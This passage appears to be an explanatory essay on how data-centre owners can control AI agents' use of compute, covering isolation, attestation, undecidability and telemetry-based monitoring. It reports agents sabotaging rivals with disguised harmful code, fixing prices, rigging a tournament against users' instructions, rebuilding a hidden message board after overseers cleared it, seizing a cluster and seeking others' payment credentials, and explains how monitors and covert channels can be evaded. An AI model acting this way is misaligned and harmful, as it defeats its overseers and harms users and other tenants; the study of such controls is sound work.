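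Unlike a Tierra program, which contained everything it needed to copy itself, a language-model agent also needs access to a model. People and agents can write new variants deliberately instead of relying on random errors. A language-model agent can also notice that it has a rival, guess the rival's goals and send it a message. Conflicts could be more damaging because agents can plan attacks, but agents can also end them by agreement.

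### Three agents and one server

Both things happened in an experiment that Anthropic based on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. The researchers told each copy to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. They had four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model.

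Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent won by forcibly locking the others out. In others, all but one gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. The rest never reached a settlement.

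Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Agents running Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

The figure for Mythos 5 counts only the final outcome, so it makes the episodes look more peaceful than they were. In some, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action sooner.

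Agents can also fail their users by agreeing to a truce. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which programming language made the program run fastest. In one of them, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their users' instructions, although those users had not agreed to the tournament.

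The agents were fighting over what one server would run, not over processing power, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about compute. It had all the conditions that make the defensive motive strong: only one version of the program could be in service, the agents' instructions conflicted, and agents could lock one another out of the server. Tenants in a well-run data centre can't normally do this to one another. The experiment therefore supports the fairly simple precaution of not giving several agents administrator rights over the same machine. Each run used three copies of one model, and different models might have found it harder to reach a truce.

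### Selling processor time

Owners can also let agents compete by paying for resources. CommerceNet cites a survey that traces the idea to 1968, when Ivan Sutherland auctioned time on a shared computer. CommerceNet credits the name "agoric systems", from the Greek for marketplace, to Miller and Drexler, who proposed that programs buy processor time and memory from machine owners and charge other programs for their services. The final user pays for everything, unless the user also owns the machine, in which case the money circulates inside it. A later proposal, *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, applies the idea to programs that move between other people's computers.

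*Incentive Engineering*, another companion paper, describes the auction. Processor time is sold in short slices, and the highest bidder for each slice wins it and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a slice is worth 12 to the hospital, 8 to the software company and 3 to the student. If all three bid those amounts, the hospital wins and pays 8. If it bid 9, it would still pay 8, so it would save nothing, and if it bid 7, it would lose the slice to the software company. Bidders therefore do best to bid what the slice is worth to them, and they don't have to guess what others will do.

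In an auction for brief slices of processor time, a waiting program cannot raise its bid, because it needs the processor to do so. The auction therefore raises waiting bids automatically, at a rate each bidder has chosen in advance, so a program with enough money eventually gets its turn. Programs rent memory and lose their space if they stop paying.

In an auction, unlike in the wasteful contest, the 8 goes to the processor's owner. If prices stay above the cost of adding processors, owners can profit by adding more, which reduces the shortage. Payment also discourages crowding, because an agent that starts nine extra processes has to pay for their time. A group of parasites like the one in EURISKO runs out of money unless someone outside the group pays for what it produces.

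An agent may still want to keep a rival off a chip as a defense, but doing so becomes expensive. If the chip is worth 8 an hour to the rival, the agent has to pay at least 8 for every hour it keeps the rival away. Only an agent with a lot of money or a lot to fear would do this for long. Such agents are a real problem for the auction, because it measures what bidders can pay, and a rich advertiser may outbid a hospital whose need is greater.

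Agents may also fix prices. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. If agents sold compute this way, buyers would pay too much. Bidders in an auction could also agree to keep their bids low.

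The greatest difficulty is that a market works only if agents cannot take what they are supposed to buy. *Comparative Ecology* contrasts markets with nature, where predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armour. Its idealised market avoids this arms race because the software makes theft impossible, just as physics makes faster-than-light travel impossible. But real systems have flaws that attackers can exploit, and the paper presents many of its conclusions as hypotheses to test.

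*Markets and Computation* requires the software to isolate programs from one another and make each one pay for the resources it uses. A program can have access to another only if it created that program, had access from the start, or received access from a program that already had it. When the buyer's and seller's machines do not trust each other, Miller and Drexler know of no secure way to transfer money without a third machine that both trust to act as a bank.

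These rules bind only the programs that run on top of the layer that enforces them. Miller and Drexler point out that a program running beneath that layer can ignore it and "wreak havoc" on the programs above. Dividing compute by price removes the need for a single planner to decide which tenant gets each slice of time, but someone still has to control the code on every machine to keep agents out of the layer that collects payments and separates tenants.

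## How a machine's owner controls which programs run

The machines' owner is responsible for keeping tenants out of the software that collects payments and separates programs. Most of the owner's tools for this limit what a program can access or how many resources it can use, and few determine which programs may run at all.

### One job from request to shutdown

Suppose one of the software company's agents needs a chip for two hours to test a new version of a program. The data centre uses Kubernetes, open-source software that manages containers across a group of servers (a cluster). The agent sends a request to the API server, the program that receives all instructions for the cluster. The request names a container image, a package that holds the program and the files it needs.

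The API server first checks who sent each request. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it can accept certificates, passwords and several kinds of token from both people and programs. If the owner allows several methods, the server tries each until one succeeds, so the check is only as strong as the weakest method. The server relies on whoever issued the credential, and it can't distinguish the company's agent from a thief who has copied the agent's token.

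The API server then checks permissions by comparing the user's name, the requested action and the affected object with policies that the owner has written. A policy might let a user view the containers in one project but not create any. The check doesn't catch mistakes in the policies or examine the program.

The request then passes to admission controllers, modules that can read its full contents and change or reject it. One of them enforces the quota by adding the requested chip to those the project already uses and rejecting the request if the total is over the limit. This check relies on each customer having only one quota, but a customer who has opened five accounts may have five quotas.

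A scheduler now picks a server with a free chip, and a management program on that server starts the container. A cautious provider starts it inside a virtual machine, which a program called a hypervisor creates and keeps separate from other virtual machines. The management program relies on the image containing what the customer meant to run. Every tenant on the server has to trust the hypervisor, or the shared kernel if the server runs only containers.

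Network rules determine which other machines a running program can contact. According to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, all containers in a cluster can communicate with one another by default, without encryption. The owner can write stricter rules, but the rules have no effect unless the installed network plugin supports them. The plugin relies on labels or addresses to identify each tenant's containers.

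The cluster logs requests from users, programs and its own control software. The log can show when an agent requested a container and which image it named, but not what the program inside computed. The log is reliable only if intruders can't edit it, so a careful owner stores it on a separate system.

The job ends when the program finishes, when its two hours run out or when someone deletes the container. The server can also slow or kill a program that exceeds its limits, as long as the owner still controls the kernel. Deleting the container stops only the processes inside it, so any account the agent has opened with another company stays open.

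### Isolation, allocation and admission

These steps combine three kinds of control. Isolation limits what a program can access, allocation limits how much of the machine's resources it can use, and admission determines which programs may start. The name "admission controller" is a little misleading, because such a module may only enforce quotas or fill in default settings without checking which program the container holds.

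Isolation stops the student's agent from reading the hospital's records, and allocation stops it from using ten chips when the student has paid for one. Only admission control could stop it from running a cryptocurrency miner or a second copy of itself on that one chip, because doing so breaks neither limit.

Commercial providers put most of their effort into isolation and allocation, because customers pay for the freedom to run arbitrary software. *Tenant Isolation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, discusses a shared service in which tenants may manage their own projects. It assumes that tenants run untrusted code, and recommends strict network rules and a small virtual machine around each group of containers. These measures are meant to contain bad programs without having to recognise them. Kubernetes refers owners to other suppliers' tools for controls on the container images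 themselves.

This division of effort makes sense for the other tenants, because if isolation and allocation hold, the hospital doesn't need to know what the student runs. But these controls do little about harm outside the data centre, such as when an agent pays its rent and uses the machine to attack strangers. They also don't stop an agent from copying itself within its allotment. To prevent unauthorised copies, an authority would need admission control, the control that providers use least.

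Some admission rules are easy to enforce because they don't require understanding the program. For example, an owner can reject every container set to run with special privileges over the server. According to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the cluster that OpenAI's agents took over at Hugging Face had no such rule.

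### Secure boot and signed code

An owner who wants to approve programs one by one must first know that the machine's own software is genuine, because a modified operating system could bypass any list of approved programs. Secure boot checks this with digital signatures. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key.

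A typical secure boot works as follows:

1. The machine starts with code that the manufacturer built into the hardware, together with a public key or its hash.
2. This code checks the signature on the firmware, the basic software that starts the machine, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.
3. The firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, which checks the kernel. The kernel can then check drivers.
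4. If a check fails, the machine refuses to run that piece of software.

The manufacturer normally holds the private key used to sign the firmware. On many servers, the firmware checks the next stage of startup against Microsoft's keys by default, though the owner can usually install others. Anyone who holds one of these private keys, including a thief, can approve new software for every machine that accepts its signatures.

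Secure boot normally ends with the operating system, but an owner can also set the operating system to run only signed programs. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the program and that nobody has changed it since. The program may still be unsafe, because the signer may have missed a flaw or approved something harmful.

### Allowlists and programs that agents write

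An allowlist is a list of approved programs, and the machine blocks any program that isn't on it. The list can identify a program by its hash or its signer. An allowlist suits the hospital because its booking system might consist of forty programs that change once a month.

It suits the software company much less. Suppose each of its 200 agents writes 30 short programs an hour, and a person needs five minutes to review one. The company would need 500 reviewers working at once to check all 6,000 programs an hour. It could let another program approve them automatically, but the list would then be only as reliable as that program, and program analysis has limits too.

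Agents can also get around many allowlists in a simpler way, by running scripts. They often write in languages such as Python, where a program called an interpreter reads the code and carries it out. If the list contains the interpreter and the owner doesn't check scripts separately, any Python script can run.

Agents raise a similar difficulty because they consist largely of data. The text files that define an OpenClaw agent aren't programs in the usual sense, and neither are a model's weights. An approved program for running models will generally load any weights in the right format. The owner could put the hashes of particular weights on the list, but even a little further training changes the hash. A strict allowlist can keep agents off the hospital's machines, but on machines meant to run agents it either blocks much of the work or allows nearly everything to run.

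### What attestation proves

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about the hardware and software that a machine is running. Secure boot blocks unapproved software, while attestation lets someone else find out what the machine has loaded. It usually works like this:

1. Before a piece of software starts, the piece before it computes its hash and sends the hash to a security chip.
2. The chip combines this hash with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value, hash of the software). Software can add to the record but can't remove an earlier entry without restarting the machine.
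3. A verifier, such as a customer's computer, sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs its current value and the random number with a private key that never leaves it. The random number proves that the statement is new.
5. The verifier checks the signature, confirms through the manufacturer's certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the value with the one it expects.

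The verifier can then send a decryption key or a confidential file only to machines that pass. It has to trust the manufacturer, the design of the chip and its own list of expected values.

Attestation describes what the machine loaded, which is a poor guide to what an agent will do later. If an attested agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and starts to follow them, the machine produces the same attestation as before, because the program and weights haven't changed. An attacker who takes over a running program through a flaw may leave the attestation unchanged too. An ordinary attestation also doesn't show where the machine is, so its location has to be checked separately.

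Tenants can use attestation to protect themselves from the owner. Before sending any data to a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a chip that some agents use to protect their keys, a tenant can ask for proof that the owner can't read what is inside. The owner then can't inspect the program, but can still demand an attestation of which program the sealed area has loaded.

A machine's owner may have even less control when the tenant is large. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI companies rent whole servers and generally give the provider only read access to the systems on them. The provider can still cut off the power or the network, but the tenant decides which programs start. The largest users of compute therefore mostly handle admission control themselves, and they are also the companies whose agents might need controlling.

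### How well isolation holds in practice

If providers hardly attempt admission control, a lot depends on isolation. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested it at 25 providers, with 32 clusters between them. Most were "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nanos and colleagues report four kinds of failure:

- Testers could see information about other tenants, such as the names of their projects and how heavily they used their chips.
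- Test programs escaped from their containers and gained full control of the system underneath.
- Testers could read other tenants' data, including traffic to AI models that served the public.
- On one cluster, a tenant could run code in another tenant's area. The testers demonstrated this between two accounts of their own.

The exposed information belonged to banks, telephone companies, universities, AI laboratories and one national intelligence agency. At one provider, a single badly configured access key separated each tenant's monitoring data from everyone else's.

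The cluster where one tenant could run code in another's area also hosted a company that sells access to AI models. An intruder there could have read prompts from the company's customers and possibly changed the model's answers. Many agents carry out commands they receive from a model, so the intruder might have gained control of machines in other buildings. A failure of isolation at one provider can therefore affect computers whose owners have never dealt with that provider.

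The testers relied on careless settings and publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, and discovered no new ones. They wrote some of their demonstrations with help from open AI models. This is worrying for a provider whose tenants include ambitious agents, because an agent would not need to discover new flaws to repeat much of this work, although the testers were experts who knew where to look.

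The test also supports the usual advice to put containers inside virtual machines. At several providers, a test program escaped from its container but was still inside a virtual machine, which separated it from the server. The testers did not try to escape from the virtual machine, so the test does not show how strong that second barrier was. Providers can separate tenants further by giving each one its own servers, but according to Kubernetes, tenants may still share the cluster's control software, which gives a skilled attacker another route.

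Reinstalling a server between tenants may not remove everything the previous tenant changed. Some network cards contain a computer with its own processor and operating system, which providers use to keep tenants separate. In the card's default mode, the server's administrator has access to this computer, and a tenant who rents a whole server is often that administrator. Nanos and colleagues found at least one server on which a tenant could reach the card in this way. Any changes a tenant made there would survive reinstallation and could affect the next tenant.

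The results don't give a failure rate, because Nanos and colleagues tested clusters that the providers had supplied and don't report how many of the 25 providers had each problem. SemiAnalysis sells research and rates these companies, so it gains from striking findings. One finding has some outside support from vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), which accepts that a provider had configured vCluster's software against vCluster's instructions. But vCluster has an interest in blaming the provider and in selling stronger isolation.

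Every provider with a reported problem either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify it, all within SemiAnalysis's 90-day limit. Many of the fixes were updates and corrected settings, so the failures look more like poor maintenance than a limit of the technology. But providers have a commercial reason to keep such failures quiet. After an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a finding.

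### Confining a program that has to see the data

Isolation keeps a program away from data that it shouldn't have, but a program that needs confidential data for its work might still pass the data on. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the confinement problem, which is how to let a customer use someone else's program while making sure that it sends nothing to anyone but the customer. For example, a hospital might hire an agent to plan its operations. The agent has to read patients' records, and its developer might like to have them.

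Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files or other records that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels exist to carry information but can carry more than they should. For instance, a developer who receives a copy of the bill could learn something from whether the program charged 103 or 104. Covert channels were not meant to carry information. A program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in its own speed.

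The simplest remedy is total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejects this as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. He proposes instead that every program a confined program calls must be either trusted or also confined. The customer should determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels, for example by calculating the bill in advance. The operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down to hide its pattern of work.

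Because full enforcement may require too many resources, Lampson also suggests accepting a leak but limiting its speed. A limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in just over four minutes, while the 54 GB of weights of a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 13,700 years. An owner could therefore tolerate a slow leak of weights but not of passwords.

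The message board that OpenAI's agents used before the attack on Hugging Face was a storage channel of the kind Lampson describes. Nanos and colleagues recount that the agents left messages on a shared server that supplied software packages. OpenAI cleared the board on 4 July, but by 8 July the agents had rebuilt it, writing their messages in directory names instead of in files. OpenAI had closed one storage channel and left another open on the same system. Lampson had doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

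### The powers that come with a new machine

Owners can reduce the damage from all these failures by following the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. This is fairly easy for permissions that exist when the task begins, but harder when an agent acquires new resources, because a new machine may come with permissions that nobody considered when approving the purchase.

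*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this gap. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one machine that can only read certain files. It places a valid order and pays the right price, but the default account on the machine it receives has administrator powers. The purchase passes every check, yet the agent now has far more power than anyone intended. If those powers include creating more machines with the same account, and each machine creates another every hour, there will be 1,024 machines after ten hours unless a quota or budget stops them.

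AWS already requires one permission to launch a machine and another to attach a particular set of powers to it, and Google Cloud has a similar rule. Zhu and Wang want to apply this idea to everything an agent might acquire, including accounts, keys and other agents. In their design, a trusted program called a broker handles each acquisition in six steps: it approves the proposal, reserves the money or other inputs, sends the order, quarantines the result, finds out what the result can actually do, and decides separately whether to activate it. During quarantine, a new machine might be switched off or cut off from the network. The agent never receives the real password, but gets a reference that works only through the broker, which checks again before each protected use.

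The broker considers all of the agent's powers together, because combinations matter. A policy might let an agent either read confidential files or publish on the internet, but not both. Zhu and Wang also require that giving up power can never break the policy. If H₂ is a permitted set of powers, and H₁ results from removing or narrowing some of them, then

safe(H₂) and H₁ ⊑ H₂ imply safe(H₁)

The owner can then always withdraw a power without creating a forbidden combination.

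Considering an agent's powers together also closes two loopholes that a spending limit leaves open. An agent could use four account names to get four free helpers when the policy allows one. The broker traces the names to the same controller and counts the helpers together. An agent could also get a refund on a purchase but keep a working key, then buy another. The broker keeps counting the first key until it has proof that nobody can use it.

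Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties for this design and report several tests:

| Test | Permitted cases | Forbidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated acquisitions | 20 of 20 accepted | 40 of 40 rejected |
| Containers on one computer | 10 of 10 completed | No unauthorised start in 10 |
| Parts of two agent programs connected to containers | 2 of 2 completed | No unauthorised start in 16 |

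In the simulation, the broker's checks took about two milliseconds for a typical complete case, excluding storage and network delays. Six simpler checks, such as one based only on price, accepted all 40 forbidden cases. This comparison illustrates what simpler checks can miss, but it doesn't measure how often existing systems fail, because Zhu and Wang built every case to pass the simpler checks.

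The tests show that the software follows its own rules in cases its designers chose. They used no live cloud service, no real payments and no AI model trying to get around the broker. Providers would also have to supply much more information. Zhu and Wang examined 32 published specifications and test descriptions for the 39 facts the broker needs, and 1,230 of the 1,248 possible entries were missing.

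The proofs also assume that every acquisition and every protected use goes through the broker. Zhu and Wang exclude direct network access and unrestricted command lines from this guarantee, but many useful agents have both. An agent that obtained someone else's payment credentials, as Claude Mythos 5 tried to do, could rent a machine from another provider without going through the broker. The design can limit what an agent gains from purchases its owner approves, but the owner still needs isolation and network limits to prevent purchases the owner hasn't approved.

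## Why the owner cannot fully know what a permitted program does

An owner can enforce isolation and quotas without knowing what a program is for, but to enforce a rule against unauthorised agents, the owner must know which programs will run one. No method can correctly determine this for every program before it starts.

### A test that cannot exist

According to Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. An owner can easily find out whether a file contains the word "agent" by searching its text. But whether running the file will ever start an agent depends on the program's behaviour, so the theorem applies.

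The proof for this case relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program eventually finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for all programs. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program C that runs H on C itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that C finishes, C runs forever, and if H predicts that C runs forever, C finishes. H is wrong about C in both cases, so H cannot exist.

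Now suppose a provider had a perfect test, T, for whether a job will ever start an agent. Anyone could use T to solve the halting problem for any program P:

1. Put P inside a simulated machine where it can compute as usual but cannot start a real agent.
2. Build a job that runs this confined version of P and, when P finishes, starts an agent.
3. Apply T to the job.

The job starts an agent only if P finishes, so T's answer also shows whether P finishes. No program can determine this for every P, so T cannot exist. The simulated machine is necessary because P might otherwise start an agent itself and then run forever, in which case T would correctly answer "yes" although P never finishes. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* uses the same construction for computer viruses and avoids this problem by redirecting P's changes to temporary copies of files.

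For example, P could search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and stop if it finds one. The provider would have to settle the conjecture to know whether the job will ever start its agent.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, reached a matching result without the halting problem. He imagined a perfect virus detector and a program containing a copy of it. The program runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus", so either result is wrong. A job could likewise run a test for agents on itself and start an agent only if it passes. Keeping the test secret would make such a job harder to write, but the test would still give the wrong answer about it.

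Cohen also proved that no procedure can always decide whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. An owner who keeps a list of banned programs therefore can't reliably recognise every rewritten version of them. Franco and Gershenson (2026) extend this result to AI agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, arguing that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one.

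What an agent can do depends on the computer it uses as well as on its language model. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a model with a limited context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of possible states. If the model can also read and rewrite an unlimited external memory, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Some common designs fall between the two, such as agents that only break tasks into smaller ones and cannot revise earlier steps. An owner who knows the weights of an approved model therefore can't predict everything that an agent built on it will do.

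### The limits of the theorem

The theorem rules out a test that is right about every program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs tenants submit. It also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, an owner could simulate a real machine until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. Evans points out that this is hopeless in practice. Even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Franco and Gershenson likewise find that agent safety becomes decidable when context and running time have fixed limits, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for them.

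An owner who accepts an imperfect answer can refuse every program that nobody has proved safe. This works well for simple programs, such as those written in a restricted language with no command for opening a network connection. If the proofs are correct and cover the right behaviour, this policy keeps out every forbidden program, but it also keeps out some harmless ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its result in its title, so adding rules reduces the number of wrongly refused programs but never to zero. As with an allowlist, the hospital could accept these wrong refusals much more easily than the software company could.

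The owner can also cap a job's time and memory. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems so that they always stop after a finite number of steps. A two-hour limit also ensures that a job stops, which bounds the damage it can do. But an agent can do a lot in two hours, and the owner still does not know what the job will do.

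If each job is limited to two hours, the owner could first run it in a sealed environment to see what it does. This would double the compute needed for every job, and the result would hold only if the real run received the same inputs. An agent that reads web pages or answers messages will receive different ones.

Finally, the owner can let the program run and watch it. The owner then doesn't have to predict what it will do, because a program that starts an agent has to do so at some moment. But unless the monitor can block the action, detection comes too late to prevent it. An hour without incident also doesn't prove the program is harmless, because it might start an agent in the next minute.

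Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect detector that watches a program's behaviour and disrupts bad behaviour. He thinks the difficulty is defining bad behaviour precisely enough to block it without also blocking useful work. An operating system can refuse a precise action such as writing to a particular file, but starting an unauthorised agent is not a precise action, because an agent consists of ordinary steps such as opening a connection, reading text and running a command.

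### When the text makes the difference

The boundary between programs and data was already a problem for virus detection. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, because it produces a program that contains an evolved version of itself. It does this only when it receives particular source code, so the owner has to examine both the compiler and its inputs to know what it will do.

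With a language model, this difficulty extends to ordinary text. Suppose a provider has approved a model server and the weights it loads. A hospital clerk asks the model to summarise a letter. An agent's scaffold sends the same server a goal, a list of tools and the output of the last command, and asks for the next command. For both requests, the server takes in tokens, does the same kind of arithmetic with the same weights and returns tokens.

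The loop and tools that turn the model into an agent run elsewhere, perhaps on a laptop in another country. An allowlist can only permit or block the server as a whole, so it cannot allow the harmless chat while blocking the unwanted agent.

Lists of tools and command output in the requests are good clues that an agent is using the server, if the owner can read them. But a programmer who asks a chatbot about an error may paste in the same material. An authorised agent's requests may also look exactly like an unauthorised agent's. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) makes a similar point about behaviour. An agent acts with its user's permissions and does much of what its user asked for, so the owner can't tell from its actions whether anyone approved it.

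One study tested how well observation can identify AI agents on company laptops. Its argument pairs each agent with a "behavioural twin", a program that opens the same connections and runs the same commands but uses an ordinary online service instead of a language model. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same answer for both. The tests covered twelve artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, with five repetitions on one computer. Two simple rules based on connections and commands flagged every twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

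The test was small, and even the better detector detected an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three. It also missed agents running in a separate Linux environment on the same laptop. A cloud provider can see less than the laptops' owner, because its tenants' programs normally run in virtual machines or containers that it observes mostly from outside. If a tenant runs the model and the agent on the same machine, there may be no outside connection that would identify either.

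Franco and Gershenson argue that agents which are provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely together. An owner who approves programs one at a time would therefore also have to consider which agents can exchange messages.

### Privacy for the tenant, blindness for the provider

Tenants have good reasons to keep a provider from reading their requests. The hospital's requests contain medical records, and the software company's contain unreleased code. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip, keeps the requests private by encrypting the tenant's memory with a key that the provider doesn't have.

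The same encryption prevents the provider from searching the memory for an unwanted agent. Attestation can show which program and weights the protected area loaded, but for a model server it doesn't show whether the text comes from a clerk or an agent. If tenants had to hand over their keys, the provider could search the memory, but the tenants would lose the protection. A tenant could instead agree to run, inside the protected area, an approved monitor that reports only certain events. Both the provider and the tenant would have to trust the monitor, and it would have the same difficulty recognising an unwanted agent.

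The provider can still measure effects that the encryption doesn't hide, including power use, network traffic and running time.

### What power use gives away

AI chips report readings such as power draw, temperature and how busy they are. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, taken once a second, to tell whether a chip is training a model. But whoever controls the machine's software could forge the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids this by clamping a probe around the chip's power cable.

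*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a similar probe but compares the current with earlier recordings of the operator's declared work, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines the use of a single meter for a whole facility to detect the regular rise and fall in power that large training runs produce about once a second.

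| Study | Signal | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable | 930 ordinary recordings on one chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | Current compared with declared work | 23.4 hours on one chip | All 188 hidden training episodes detected, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds |
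| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | Simulated data | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected, at a 1% false-alarm rate |

Training is recognisable partly because it takes more computation than inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. Both involve processing text, but training also requires calculating how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text, according to Rahman and Tajdari. An operator can spread this energy use out or mix it with other work, but can't avoid it without training less.

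Disguise makes detection harder. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43% to 87% of the disguised training that was hardest to detect, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In the facility simulation, at least 87% of runs using the most effective disguise were still detected over a whole day, and small-scale training experiments suggested that training with this disguise would require 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

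Each method also depends on something the operator might control. The chip's readings must be genuine, and an external probe requires physical access. Kimpson's comparison requires recordings of the declared work alone. If the operator secretly trains a model while an inspector makes those recordings, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

These methods were built to detect training, which is their greatest limitation for a provider worried about agents. A working agent runs a finished model, so its chip does inference, as it would for a chatbot. The measurements could help catch an agent that secretly trains a new model. They might also catch one that mines cryptocurrency on chips meant for training, as ROME did, because Rahman and Tajdari required their classifier to distinguish mining from training. Rahman and Tajdari provide no evidence that a power meter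 can distinguish an authorised agent from an unauthorised second copy.

### Traffic and running time

Network traffic offers better clues about agents. Encryption hides the content of messages but not their size and timing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) finds that agents are recognisable because their work generates distinctive bursts of different kinds of data. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines whether an observer can infer the task of a group of cooperating agents, even after seeing only some of their connections.

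These methods rely on observing traffic on the network, so they miss an agent that exchanges messages with a model on the same machine. Canale and Soulis add that traffic analysis gives only a probability and does not identify the program or its user.

Traffic analysis can also undo some of the privacy that encryption provides. The 2025 study treats traffic patterns as a danger to users because a long record of an agent's traffic can reveal personal characteristics. Other researchers have used similar signals to infer the topics of conversations with language models and to reconstruct prompts and answers. A provider that collected this data to find unwanted agents would hold sensitive information about its other tenants. Power measurements may carry a similar risk if they are detailed enough. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights.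 Rahman and Tajdari's slower readings are more private by design because they record only general effects such as heat and power.

Providers record running time for billing and can use it to decide which programs to check, such as a job that used to take an hour and now runs all night. But the student's agent did this within its allotment, and a busy website also runs all night.

### Why most alarms would be false

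Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose a provider runs a million jobs, of which ten are forbidden. Its detector catches 99% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

forbidden jobs flagged = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

harmless jobs flagged = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The provider gets about 1,010 alarms, of which only ten, or about 1%, are correct. If a person needs half an hour to check each one, checking them all takes about 505 hours. If the provider instead stops every flagged job automatically, it interrupts about a thousand harmless jobs to stop ten forbidden ones.

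| Forbidden jobs per million | Forbidden jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.001% | 20 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 1,989 | 50% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 3.06% | 30,610 | 0.03% |

The last row uses the rates that Rahman and Tajdari report for undisguised work and assumes that they would hold for whole jobs at a provider. In this example, only about one alarm in 3,100 would be correct, despite an accuracy of 98.2%. A provider could adjust the classifier's threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

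Disguise makes the detector worse in a way that the provider would hardly notice. If the detector caught only 43% of the forbidden jobs instead of 99%, it would miss about six of the ten, but the total in the first row would fall only from 1,010 alarms to 1,004.

Continuous monitoring adds more false alarms because each additional check can be wrong. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even a tenth of that number would be a lot to investigate.

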